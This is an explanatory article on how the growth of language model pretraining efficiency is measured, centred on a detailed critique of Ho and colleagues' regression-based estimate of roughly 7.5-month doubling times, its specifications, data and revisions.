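# Estimating language model pretraining efficiency by regression across published models

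## What does pretraining efficiency mean, and how can it be measured?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Developers make one mainly by pretraining, in which they run the network over an enormous body of text, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust the network's internal numbers after each batch to improve the predictions. This takes a great deal of computation. The same amount of computation produces a better model now than it did ten years ago, because researchers have found better network designs and training procedures and assembled better text. The usual definition of efficiency, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adopts, is that one model is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less computation.

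The growth rate of pretraining efficiency is harder to establish. The best-known estimate is from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Forecasts of AI progress use such rates as inputs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies efficiency gains by growth in hardware and investment, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the language-model estimate in a model of AI speeding up its own development.

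Pretraining is only the first stage of building a modern AI system. Developers then refine the model with further training on chosen examples and with rewards for good answers (post-training). Many systems also use extra computation when answering, for instance to write out long reasoning before they reply. Both raise performance on practical tasks, but neither counts as pretraining efficiency, and Ho and colleagues deliberately leave them out. This omission matters more today than it did in 2023. The research group Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter, that developers of leading models now rely heavily on post-training but publish too little about its cost for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

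### Parameters, tokens and loss

Two numbers describe the size of a pretraining run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of training tokens, a token being one of the units (whole words or fragments) into which a procedure called a tokenizer splits the text. Together they determine the training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations in the run, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations):

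C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. To make a prediction for one token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, because, as *CWM* (2025) notes, the calculation must be done with respect to both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. The total is therefore 6N operations per token. The rule leaves out some operations, chiefly those that grow with the length of text the model considers at once, but it is good enough for most purposes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a fuller count for models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the fuller count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. The paper's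 large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is cross-entropy loss, the average negative natural log of the probability it gives to each actual next token. Loss is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69 nats; at one in twenty, the loss is 3.0 nats. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3.0 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 20, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A drop of only 0.1 nats lowers perplexity by almost a tenth, so small differences in loss matter. Both measures depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. An alternative measure,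 bits per byte, avoids this dependence.

### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the resources that go into training. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and summarised the results in what researchers now call the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens, D. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

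Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, but these values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best solution, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding the exponents had increased the error. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio that Chinchilla itself used. The five constants were poorly fitted even though one laboratory had made hundreds of runs for the purpose. Anyone who fits a similar formula to results gathered from many laboratories has less suitable data.

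With the corrected constants, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the parameter penalty and doubling the tokens removes about 22% of the data penalty, so each further doubling lowers the loss by less. The formula also shows that efficiency can improve just by dividing the same compute better between parameters and tokens. Gopher, a predecessor of Chinchilla, used roughly the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher's proportions and 1.97 for Chinchilla's. Since 1.82 of each loss is irreducible, the part that training can affect is about 14% lower with Chinchilla's proportions.

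The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, many developers deliberately train a small model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Such a model has a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved. It would look inefficient if judged on compute alone, which is one reason to account for parameters and tokens separately in any comparison.

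### Effective compute and doubling time

The constants in a scaling law describe one way of building and training a model. With better methods or better data, a developer can reach the same loss with fewer parameters, fewer tokens or both. Researchers express this improvement as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. For example, if 2023 methods need a quarter of the compute that 2020 methods needed to reach the same loss, a 2023 training run of 10²² FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²² FLOP relative to 2020.

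The corresponding term for a single innovation is compute-equivalent gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define it as the factor f for which the new method, with compute C/f, matches the old method with compute C. They let f vary with C, so a threefold gain, for example, strictly holds only at a stated amount of compute.

The doubling time is the time in which efficiency gains alone double effective compute. It is also the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halves, so "doubling" and "halving" refer to the same rate. To turn a doubling time of T months into a yearly factor, one raises 2 to the power 12/T:

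| Doubling time | Gain in one year | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 181 times |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 102 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 32 times |
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 13 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 6 times |

Modest disagreements about the doubling time thus become large ones after a few years. Some authors also quote a continuous growth rate, which can cause confusion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, converts a doubling time of 8.4 months into a rate of 0.99 per year. This means multiplication by e^0.99, or about 2.7, each year, but a reader might take it for growth of 99%.

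These figures exclude growth in physical compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and this growth multiplies with gains in efficiency.

### Three ways to measure it

The most direct method is to retrain old and new designs under the same conditions and record how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image classification. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained open-source versions of well-known later designs from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of images. By 2019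 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that level, because it made 22 times fewer passes over the data and each pass took half as many operations. This corresponds to training efficiency doubling every 16 months.

Retraining lets a researcher change one thing at a time and credit the gain to a particular cause, but the result still depends on judgements about how to train. Hernandez and Brown found that smoothing the learning rate schedule often raised a design's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, at almost the same accuracy, their headline figure would have been 30 rather than 44.

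The larger obstacle is cost. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that developers can typically afford to train a large model only once, so nobody will repeat such a run with 2012 methods for comparison. Experimenters work at small scale instead. Gundlach and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on transformers (the network design behind nearly all current language models) with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, whereas Chinchilla has 70 billion. It is an open question whether gains at one size carry over to the other, and these experiments alone cannot settle it.

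Researchers can also avoid training new models by comparing published ones of equal performance. They pick a level of capability and measure how fast the least training compute used to reach it falls over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses this method for models released between 2023 and 2025. The method needs a compute estimate and a release date for every model, a performance measure that all of them share, and several models at nearly the same level. The last requirement is hard to meet, and with few models the results can be absurd. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly five times less training compute. If that fivefold monthly improvement continued for a year, it would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

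The result also depends on the accuracy level chosen, including when efficiency is measured by retraining. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated from a fitted model that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months. Early designs can reach an easy target with moderate extra compute but might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one.

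Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used regression, which can include published models at all levels of performance at once. They fitted a single formula in which accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. The ratio of the effect of publication year to the effect of compute gives the extra compute equivalent to a year of progress. With this method, researchers don't need to retrain models or find ones with equal performance, as they do in the other designs. However, they must assume that the formula holds across all the models, and they must know the size, data, date and score of each.

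Besides having a low cost, regression across published models shows each method at the scale its developers chose for it. This matters because some methods may help only in large runs, and a small retraining experiment would miss their benefit. The weakness is that developers changed method and scale together instead of holding one constant.

Erdil and Besiroglu used a dataset of 124 computer vision models, with at most three from any one paper. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.4 to 8. They suggested that Hernandez and Brown found a slower rate because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target and because old designs benefit from modern software when retrained today. The first reason seems stronger, since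 faster software does not change the number of operations, although Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that their version of AlexNet started from better initial settings than the original.

The vision study also had problems that have recurred with the method since. The dataset was too small to estimate the effect of training data reliably, and the unconstrained fit gave unrealistic values in about 5% of the random resamples that Erdil and Besiroglu used to gauge uncertainty, so they had to add prior assumptions to keep the coefficients realistic. They also assumed a constant rate of progress because the data could not support anything more flexible, and they warned readers not to conclude that progress had actually been steady. Two years later, Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, applied the approach to language models, starting from the Chinchilla law.

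## How does a regression turn published results into a doubling time?

The Chinchilla law predicts loss from parameters and tokens but not date, so a model built with later and better methods should have a lower loss than the law predicts. Ho and colleagues measure progress from this gap by fitting a version of the law to models from many years and estimating how much of the fall in loss remains after accounting for growth in parameters and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the approach to the Solow residual, which economists use to measure productivity as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. Ho and colleagues' residual combines all other causes of lower published losses, including better network designs and better text, but also any changes in scoring practice.

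### Effective parameters and effective data

The method assumes that better techniques make each parameter and each token count for more. Let t be the number of years between a reference date and a model's publication, with fractions of a year allowed. Effective parameters and effective data are then

N_eff = N × e^(g_N t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D t)

where g_N and g_D are constant growth rates. If g_D were 0.7, for example, a model published one year after the reference date would learn as much from its text as an earlier model would from twice as much, because e^0.7 is about 2.

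Putting these quantities into the Chinchilla law in place of N and D gives

L = E + A/N_eff^α_param + B/D_eff^β_data

Here α_param and β_data are the scaling exponents α and β under longer names. Writing out the effective quantities separates the date from the size of the model:

L = E + (A/N^α_param) × e^(−α_year t) + (B/D^β_data) × e^(−β_year t)

with α_year = α_param × g_N and β_year = β_data × g_D. This is the augmented scaling law. A published paper can supply L, N, D and t for each model, and the regression finds the constants that fit all the models best.

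The year coefficients α_year and β_year measure how quickly the two penalties shrink when N and D stay the same. They are not yet rates of efficiency growth, because they refer to loss and efficiency refers to resources. Dividing them by the scaling exponents makes the conversion: g_N = α_year/α_param and g_D = β_year/β_data. The doubling time for effective parameters, T_N, is the time at which e^(g_N T_N) equals 2, and T_D is the same for data:

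T_N = (α_param/α_year) × ln 2

T_D = (β_data/β_year) × ln 2

Erdil and Besiroglu built their vision formula in a similar way, with a year coefficient for compute and another for the number of images. Ho and colleagues replaced compute with parameters, which brings their formula closer to the Chinchilla law.

### Why the growth rates add

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is

6 × N_eff × D_eff = 6ND × e^((g_N + g_D) t)

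The two growth rates add because the two quantities multiply. Doubling times are inversely proportional to growth rates, so

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Suppose effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data doubles every 12. After 24 months, effective parameters have doubled and effective data has quadrupled, so effective compute has grown eightfold. That is three doublings in 24 months, or one every 8 months, which matches the formula.

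This product can be treated as effective compute because developers can reallocate compute between model size and data. If data efficiency improves but model size stays fixed, the parameter penalty doesn't change, and a developer with a small model might gain little. The best response is to train a larger model on less text, so that some of the gain in data efficiency also reduces the parameter penalty.

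The algebra makes this exact. Suppose a developer has compute C at time t and wants the lowest loss. The constraint C = 6ND fixes the product of effective parameters and effective data at

K = N_eff × D_eff = (C/6) × e^((g_N + g_D) t)

The developer can choose how to divide K between the two but cannot change K itself. The next step is to substitute D_eff = K/N_eff into the loss and set the derivative with respect to N_eff to zero, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) does for the ordinary law. At the minimum, α_param times the parameter penalty equals β_data times the data penalty, and the best effective size is

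N_eff = G × K^(β_data/(α_param + β_data)), where G = (α_param A/(β_data B))^(1/(α_param + β_data))

This is the solution that Hoffmann and colleagues give for the ordinary law, with K in place of C/6. Both penalties then fall at the same rate as K grows, and the best achievable loss is

L_best = E + constant × K^(−α_param β_data/(α_param + β_data))

*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to scaling laws for particle physics, gives the same exponent for the case without progress. The growth rates g_N and g_D appear in the answer only as a sum, within K. A developer with compute C at time t can therefore reach the same loss as one with compute C × e^((g_N + g_D) t) at the reference date.

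Ho and colleagues also calculated the doubling time numerically, because they were not sure the simple formula was consistent with the best allocation. They found the lowest loss for compute budgets C and 2C, then searched for how long progress alone would take to bring the same reduction. For their preferred specification, this gave a median of 6.1 months with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3, the same as the formula's result. The derivation above guarantees this match if the developer reallocates at the later date. If N and D stay at their original values, the match is still very close for a single doubling, since at the best allocation a 1% gain in effective parameters lowers the loss by as much as a 1% gain in effective data. Both calculations use the same fitted coefficients, so their agreement is a check on the arithmetic but adds no evidence about the rate.

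The published models often split compute between parameters and training tokens in a way that was far from optimal, and the ratio of tokens to parameters spans about five orders of magnitude across the dataset. For a model whose ratio is far from optimal, a year of progress may be worth more or less compute than the sum rule implies, unless the developer also changes the ratio.

### The preferred specification

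A specification is one version of the regression formula, defined by which terms it includes and which parameters may vary between test texts. The dataset has three test texts. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank is an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Ho and colleagues prefer a specification they call model 7, in which A and B differ by test text while the scaling exponents and year coefficients are the same for all three.

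Each benchmark has its own constants because the same model can have quite different losses on different texts. Even the two WikiText benchmarks, which share a test set, are normally scored with different vocabularies, of about 268,000 and 22,000 tokens. The typical vocabulary for Penn Treebank is about 10,000. If all three benchmarks had the same constants, a change in which one researchers preferred could look like a change in efficiency. Sharing the exponents and year coefficients lets results from all three benchmarks contribute to one estimate of the rate.

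For fitting, Ho and colleagues write each penalty as an exponential and measure N and D relative to minimum values in the dataset, N₀ and D₀:

L = exp[a − α_year t − α_param ln(N/N₀)] + exp[b − β_year t − β_data ln(D/D₀)]

The constants a and b replace A and B. Their fitted values on WikiText-103 are 0.903 and 0.791, so a model with N₀ parameters and D₀ tokens at the reference date has a predicted loss of e^0.903 + e^0.791, or 4.67 nats. With a thousand times as many parameters and tokens, the predicted loss falls to 3.18 nats. If that larger model is published five years later, its predicted loss is 2.88 nats.

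In this specification, D is the size of the training dataset, not counting repeated passes over the same text. Some papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes, so their true training compute is far above 6ND. Ho and colleagues chose the simpler measure partly because repeated passes bring diminishing returns. With this measure, however, any trend in the number of passes can affect the year coefficients.

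Model 7 also sets the irreducible loss, E, to zero, which cannot be literally true. Ho and colleagues left E out because their data gave poor estimates of it and because adding it hardly changed the doubling time. The doubling time should be somewhat robust to this omission, because it depends on the ratio between the exponents and the year coefficients, and leaving out E shrinks both. The exponents shrink because the total loss falls by a smaller proportion than the part above E. However, their direct check is weak evidence of robustness, because the model they fitted with E was very close to model 7. Its estimates of E were 0.000 nats for WikiText-103 and about −0.11 for WikiText-2, and a negative value is impossible.

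### Choosing among 90 candidates

Model 7 was one of 15 candidate structures. Some of the others let the year coefficients or exponents differ by test text, some allowed progress only in parameters or only in data, and a few let the exponents depend on architecture or date. Ho and colleagues fitted each structure with six strengths of regularization, including zero, which made 90 combinations. Regularization penalizes large coefficients, which makes a formula less likely to fit noise.

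They compared the combinations by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each combination, they set aside one model, fitted the formula to all the others, and recorded the squared error in predicting the missing model's loss. They repeated this for every model and averaged the errors. A formula with too many coefficients may follow the data closely but will tend to predict missing models badly, so the test guards against needless complexity. The test is a little too lenient here because the dataset includes up to three models from the same paper, so models closely related to the missing one may remain in the fit.

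The lowest average errors across the six penalty strengths show what the test could and could not decide:

| Structure | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| As model 7, but with no date terms | 0.0629 |
| Model 7 | 0.0468 |
| As model 7, but with progress in data only (model 8) | 0.0467 |
| As model 7, but with progress in parameters only (model 9) | 0.0461 |
| As model 7, but with one year coefficient for both penalties (model 12) | 0.0457 |
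| As model 7, but with separate year coefficients for each test text (model 10) | 0.0422 |

Including the date cuts the squared error by about a quarter. But the cross-validation does not show whether progress came through parameters or data, because a formula with progress in parameters alone predicts as well as one with progress in data alone.

Ho and colleagues chose model 7 even though model 10 predicted better. Model 7 has fewer coefficients, performs "essentially as well" and gives a single rate of progress, where model 10 gives a different rate for each test text. The claim about performance is debatable, because the gap between the two models is more than a quarter of the improvement that came from adding dates. A single rate is easier to interpret, but model 10's better predictions suggest that measured progress may have differed between the texts.

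An average squared error of 0.0468 means that the regression's prediction for an individual model is typically off by about 0.22 nats. One year of progress lowers the loss by only about 0.1 nats, according to the fitted coefficients. Estimating the trend reliably therefore requires averaging over many models.

Ho and colleagues used a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty. They drew a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, with replacement, so some models appeared more than once and on average more than a third were left out. They refitted the formula, calculated the doubling time and repeated the process 100 times. The median result is 6.1 months, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With 100 resamples, only about five results lie beyond each end of the interval, so the ends are approximate. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the choice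 of model 7. Pooling results across the different structures raises the median to 7.5 months, which is the basis for the usual figure of about eight.

### From the coefficients to months

The published coefficients are enough to reproduce the central result:

| Coefficient | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| α_year | −0.001 | −0.032 to 0.017 |
| α_param | 0.083 | 0.058 to 0.102 |
| β_year | 0.038 | 0.017 to 0.082 |
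| β_data | 0.030 | 0.020 to 0.050 |

The growth rates are

g_N = −0.001/0.083 = −0.012 per year

g_D = 0.038/0.030 = 1.267 per year

g_N + g_D = 1.255 per year

T_C = ln 2/1.255 = 0.55 years, or 6.6 months

Effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.255, or about 3.5, each year. The small difference from the bootstrap median of 6.1 months is not a concern, because rounding to three decimals alone allows values from 6.4 to 6.9 months, and the median of a ratio over many resamples need not equal the ratio of the main estimates.

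Perplexity provides a second check. Under the best allocation, these coefficients imply that a year of progress lowers the loss by about 2.7%. For a model with a loss of 3.5 nats, this is a drop of just under 0.1 nats, which lowers perplexity by about 9%. Ho and colleagues report around 10% per year.

A modest improvement in loss becomes a large gain in efficiency because the exponent β_data is so small. The data penalty shrinks by 3.7% in one year, while doubling the training data shrinks it by only 2.1%. A year is therefore equivalent to about 1.8 doublings of data, and five years to a 560-fold increase. But in the controlled experiments behind the Chinchilla law, doubling the tokens removed about 22% of the data penalty. The missing floor accounts for some of this difference. Ho and colleagues think the range of training compute in their dataset also matters, since about 80% of the models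 with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes.

Because the exponent is a divisor, small changes to it have a large effect on the doubling time. The March 2024 preprint by Ho and colleagues had coefficients of 0.004 and 0.068 for parameters and 0.036 and 0.040 for data. These give a growth rate of 0.96 per year and a doubling time of 8.7 months, close to the preprint's bootstrap median of 8.4. The later version followed a second review of the data that corrected some errors. Changing only β_data in the preprint, from 0.040 to 0.030, shortens the doubling time from 8.7 months to 6.6.

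### A ratio of two uncertain numbers

Almost all the measured progress is in the data term. The estimate for g_N is slightly negative. Taken literally, it would mean effective parameters halve every 58 years, which is indistinguishable from no change. When Ho and colleagues divided the improvement between pairs of well-known models into its sources, parameter efficiency's share was almost always 0%.

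In the bootstrap, α_year and β_year tend to move in opposite directions, so resamples with more progress in parameters have less in data. The total is therefore better determined than the split, and the estimates don't establish that researchers learned to use text better but made no progress with parameters. The cross-validation results also suggest that the split is uncertain, as does the contrast with vision, where Erdil and Besiroglu found nearly all the progress in the compute term and no statistically significant progress in the data term. Even a real gain in the data term could come from cleaner or more informative text or from methods that learn more from the same text, and the formula cannot distinguish the two.

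Combining the low end of the interval for β_data with the high end for β_year gives a doubling time for effective data of 2 months, and the opposite combination gives 24 months. These extremes rarely occur in the same resample, so the interval for effective compute is narrower than 2 to 24 months.

Doubling times are hard to interpret when the growth rate might be zero. As growth slows towards zero, the doubling time approaches infinity, and if growth turns slightly negative, the doubling time becomes a large negative number. When Ho and colleagues fitted only non-transformer models, they obtained a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months. Read literally, this interval includes efficiency doubling in less than 8 months and halving in less than 11.7 months, but it excludes no change at all, because no change corresponds to an infinite doubling time. We can conclude only that there were too few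 data. An interval for the growth rate would avoid this problem.

### Assumptions built into the formula

Because g_N and g_D are constants, the formula describes smooth exponential progress over the whole period. A sudden advance followed by several years of little progress would appear as a steady trend. Ho and colleagues tested for a single change in the rate of progress at various dates and found no strong evidence of one, but they acknowledge that the method has too little statistical power to detect a modest change.

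The formula also gives every developer the same efficiency at the same date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this means no leading company could have better methods than another, or than a university group, in the same year. Whitfill instead treats the exponential trend as an average, with each model's efficiency above or below it. These deviations would not bias the regression if they were unrelated to how much data and compute developers chose to use. But a laboratory normally tests its methods in small experiments before it decides on the size of a large run. If better methods lead it to choose a larger or smaller run, the regression will attribute some of the effect of the methods to size, or the reverse. This biases the estimated scaling exponent, and therefore the estimated rate of progress.

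Finally, the Chinchilla law came from dense transformers, in which every parameter is used to process every token. The language dataset contains 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of which are recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. Ho and colleagues defend the shared formula by arguing that recurrent networks also follow scaling laws and that many different specifications gave similar rates. But model 7 also assumes that recurrent networks have the same scaling exponents as transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found experimental evidence that the exponents differ. In the cross-validation, a structure with separate exponents for transformers also had a somewhat lower error (0.0438) than model 7.

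## What did the main study find, and how firm is the figure?

Ho and colleagues built their dataset mostly from other researchers' published results. They collected about 410 models from 226 papers, dated 2012 to 2023, with perplexity scores on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. They chose these three texts because researchers had used them for many years, so old and new models could be compared on the same tests. They also scored 25 models with public software.

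### The dataset

Ho and colleagues included a model in the regression only if they knew its perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. They also removed some unsuitable models, including ones that look up text in an outside store while predicting, ones compressed after training, and ones that learned from the outputs of a larger model (distillation). Such techniques can change how loss depends on parameters and data. This left 231 models, spanning more than eight orders of magnitude in training compute. Because of these exclusions, the estimate leaves out any efficiency gains from retrieval, compression or distillation.

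The main fit uses at most three models from any one paper, because models from the same paper tend to share methods and so provide less evidence than independent results. It is unclear whether the 231 models were counted before or after this cap. The main text describes removing about 50 more models, which would leave roughly 180, but the paper's counts of transformers and other designs add up to 230.

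The regression mostly compares the better results of each period, not a random sample of training runs. When a paper reported ten or more models, Ho and colleagues gave priority to those with the lowest perplexity of their kind, and they left out minor variations that did not change the number of parameters. Researchers also tend to publish their successes.

Many papers omit basic information. If a paper gave no parameter count, Ho and colleagues took the count from the earlier model that the paper's model was based on, found it in another paper, or calculated it from the size of the network's layers. The number of epochs, or passes over the training text, was harder to recover and remained unknown for around 100 models. The study covers 2012 to 2023, but data are sparse before 2017, and the earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014.

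### Two versions of the estimate

The study first appeared as a preprint in March 2024. Ho and colleagues presented a revised version in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The two versions give these doubling times, in months:

| | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Model 7, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Model 7, 90% interval | not given | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Model 7, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
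| Pooled specifications, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Pooled specifications, 90% interval | not given | 1.7 to 22.5 |
| Pooled specifications, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

The later version's main text calls 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, but its abstract gives around 2 to 22 months as a 90% interval. The abstract's label is almost certainly right, because a footnote that compares the new results with the preprint's 95% intervals gives a wider range of 0.9 to 24.6 months.

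The preprint and NeurIPS abstracts both give a doubling time of about eight months, but the interval widened from 5 to 14 months in the preprint to 2 to 22 months in the NeurIPS version. Most of this change comes from Ho and colleagues switching from the interval for model 7 alone to the pooled interval, which already ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months in the preprint.

Ho and colleagues explain in an appendix that the estimates changed because they corrected errors after a second review of the data and changed how they pooled the specifications. Only the corrections could affect model 7, whose median fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months. This shift is well within the uncertainty they originally reported, as they point out, but that comparison is too generous. A bootstrap interval describes how far the estimate might move with a different sample of models. The two versions used largely the same models, so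 their estimates should agree much more closely than estimates from separate samples would.

The shift also compounds over time. Over nine years, a doubling time of 8.4 months gives about a 7,400-fold efficiency gain, and one of 6.1 months gives about a 210,000-fold gain.

Sources still give different intervals for this study. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, gives 5 to 14 months in its online summary. In its February 2026 newsletter, it restates the result as a threefold gain per year with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times, calculated on updated data, which corresponds to doubling times of about 2 to 20 months. Epoch AI also reports there that Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, which did not change the numbers very much. The best summary of the published study is a doubling time of 7.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, for models released between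 2012 and 2023.

### Sampling and specification

The intervals for model 7 reflect only sampling uncertainty from the choice of language models in the dataset. The pooled intervals also include uncertainty about the regression specification.

Ho and colleagues pooled the bootstrap results from 13 of their 15 candidate structures, each with the regularization strength that predicted best, and took the median and percentiles of the combined list. The pooled median is not far from model 7's, but the range is far wider. The upper end of the 90% interval is 13 times the lower end, compared with 3.4 times for model 7. In yearly terms, the range of efficiency gains is 2.1 to 12 times for model 7 and 1.4 to about 130 times for the pooled results. The choice of formula therefore matters at least as much as the choice of published models.

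The preprint's pooling method hid some of this. Ho and colleagues combined the ten best pairs of structure and regularization strength, so the same structure could appear several times. In the preprint's table of prediction errors, the ten best pairs came from only five structures. The newer method counts each structure once and so represents a wider range of formulas.

The data review also weakened the case for preferring model 7. In the preprint, model 7 had the second-lowest prediction error of the 15 structures. With the corrected data, ten other structures have lower errors, though often only slightly. Model 7 is still a reasonable choice, but its narrower interval does not represent the uncertainty of the whole study.

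Even the pooled interval covers only the formulas that Ho and colleagues included. They tried another that used total training compute in place of separate terms for parameters and data, and it gave doubling times of roughly one to five months. They rejected it because it treats every split of compute between parameters and data as equally good. It implies, for instance, that a model with a single parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens would perform as well as one with a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

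This is a strong objection, but a second reason they give no longer holds. They write that the compute-only formula predicts far worse than all the others. That was true in the preprint, where its squared error was 0.72, against about 0.05 for model 7. In the NeurIPS version its error is 0.055, which is worse than model 7 but better than the formulas with no date terms.

All the pooled formulas also use the same dataset and assume that every developer is equally efficient at a given date. If a shared assumption is wrong, pooling the formulas cannot reveal the error. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary that there is substantial uncertainty about how to model progress, and that reducing it will be hard without much more and better data.

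### What counts as training data?

Model 7 measures training data by dataset size, ignoring repeated passes. Ho and colleagues tested two alternatives. The first, tokens seen, multiplies dataset size by the number of epochs. The second also counts repeated text but gives later passes less weight, because earlier research had found that repetition helps much less after about four epochs. For each alternative, they either dropped the models with an unknown number of epochs or assumed one epoch for them.

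The results, in months with 95% intervals, differ considerably between the two versions of the study:

| Definition of training data | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size (model 7) | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens seen, unknowns dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen, one epoch assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Diminishing returns, unknowns dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
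| Diminishing returns, one epoch assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

(The lower end for model 7 is 2.6 months in this comparison and 2.4 in the footnote mentioned above.)

In the preprint, Ho and colleagues concluded that their results were robust to the definition of training data. The corrected data support this less well, and in the NeurIPS version they call the estimates highly noisy. The intervals overlap, but the medians under the alternative definitions range from 1.7 to 5.8 months, all shorter than the main estimate. The median for tokens seen, assuming one epoch, fell from 9.1 months to 1.7 after the review.

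We would expect shorter doubling times if older models made more passes over smaller datasets. Counting those passes raises the amount of data that older models used, so data grew less over time and the regression attributes more of the improvement to the release date. But the two rows with dropped models are hard to interpret this way, because losing around 100 models could have moved the estimate as much as the change in definition did.

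The lower end of the range, −7.3 months, would mean that efficiency fell. The range extends below zero because, in some resamples, the estimated gain from larger models and datasets exceeded the total improvement, making the estimated contribution of the date negative. Ho and colleagues therefore report no statistically significant gain in compute efficiency under this definition.

They suggest that assuming one epoch when a paper doesn't report the number is a poor choice, which seems right given that some papers report hundreds. They are also sceptical of counting tokens seen, because this treats the hundredth pass over a text as being as useful as the first. But the number of tokens seen determines training compute, so it is the natural measure for a claim about compute. Counting repeated text with diminishing returns is probably the most realistic option, and it gives 5.8 months, close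 to the main estimate, if unreported epoch counts are assumed to be one. Cross-validation does not show which measure is best, since a formula that accounts for epochs predicts about as well as model 7, with a lowest squared error of 0.0456 against 0.0468.

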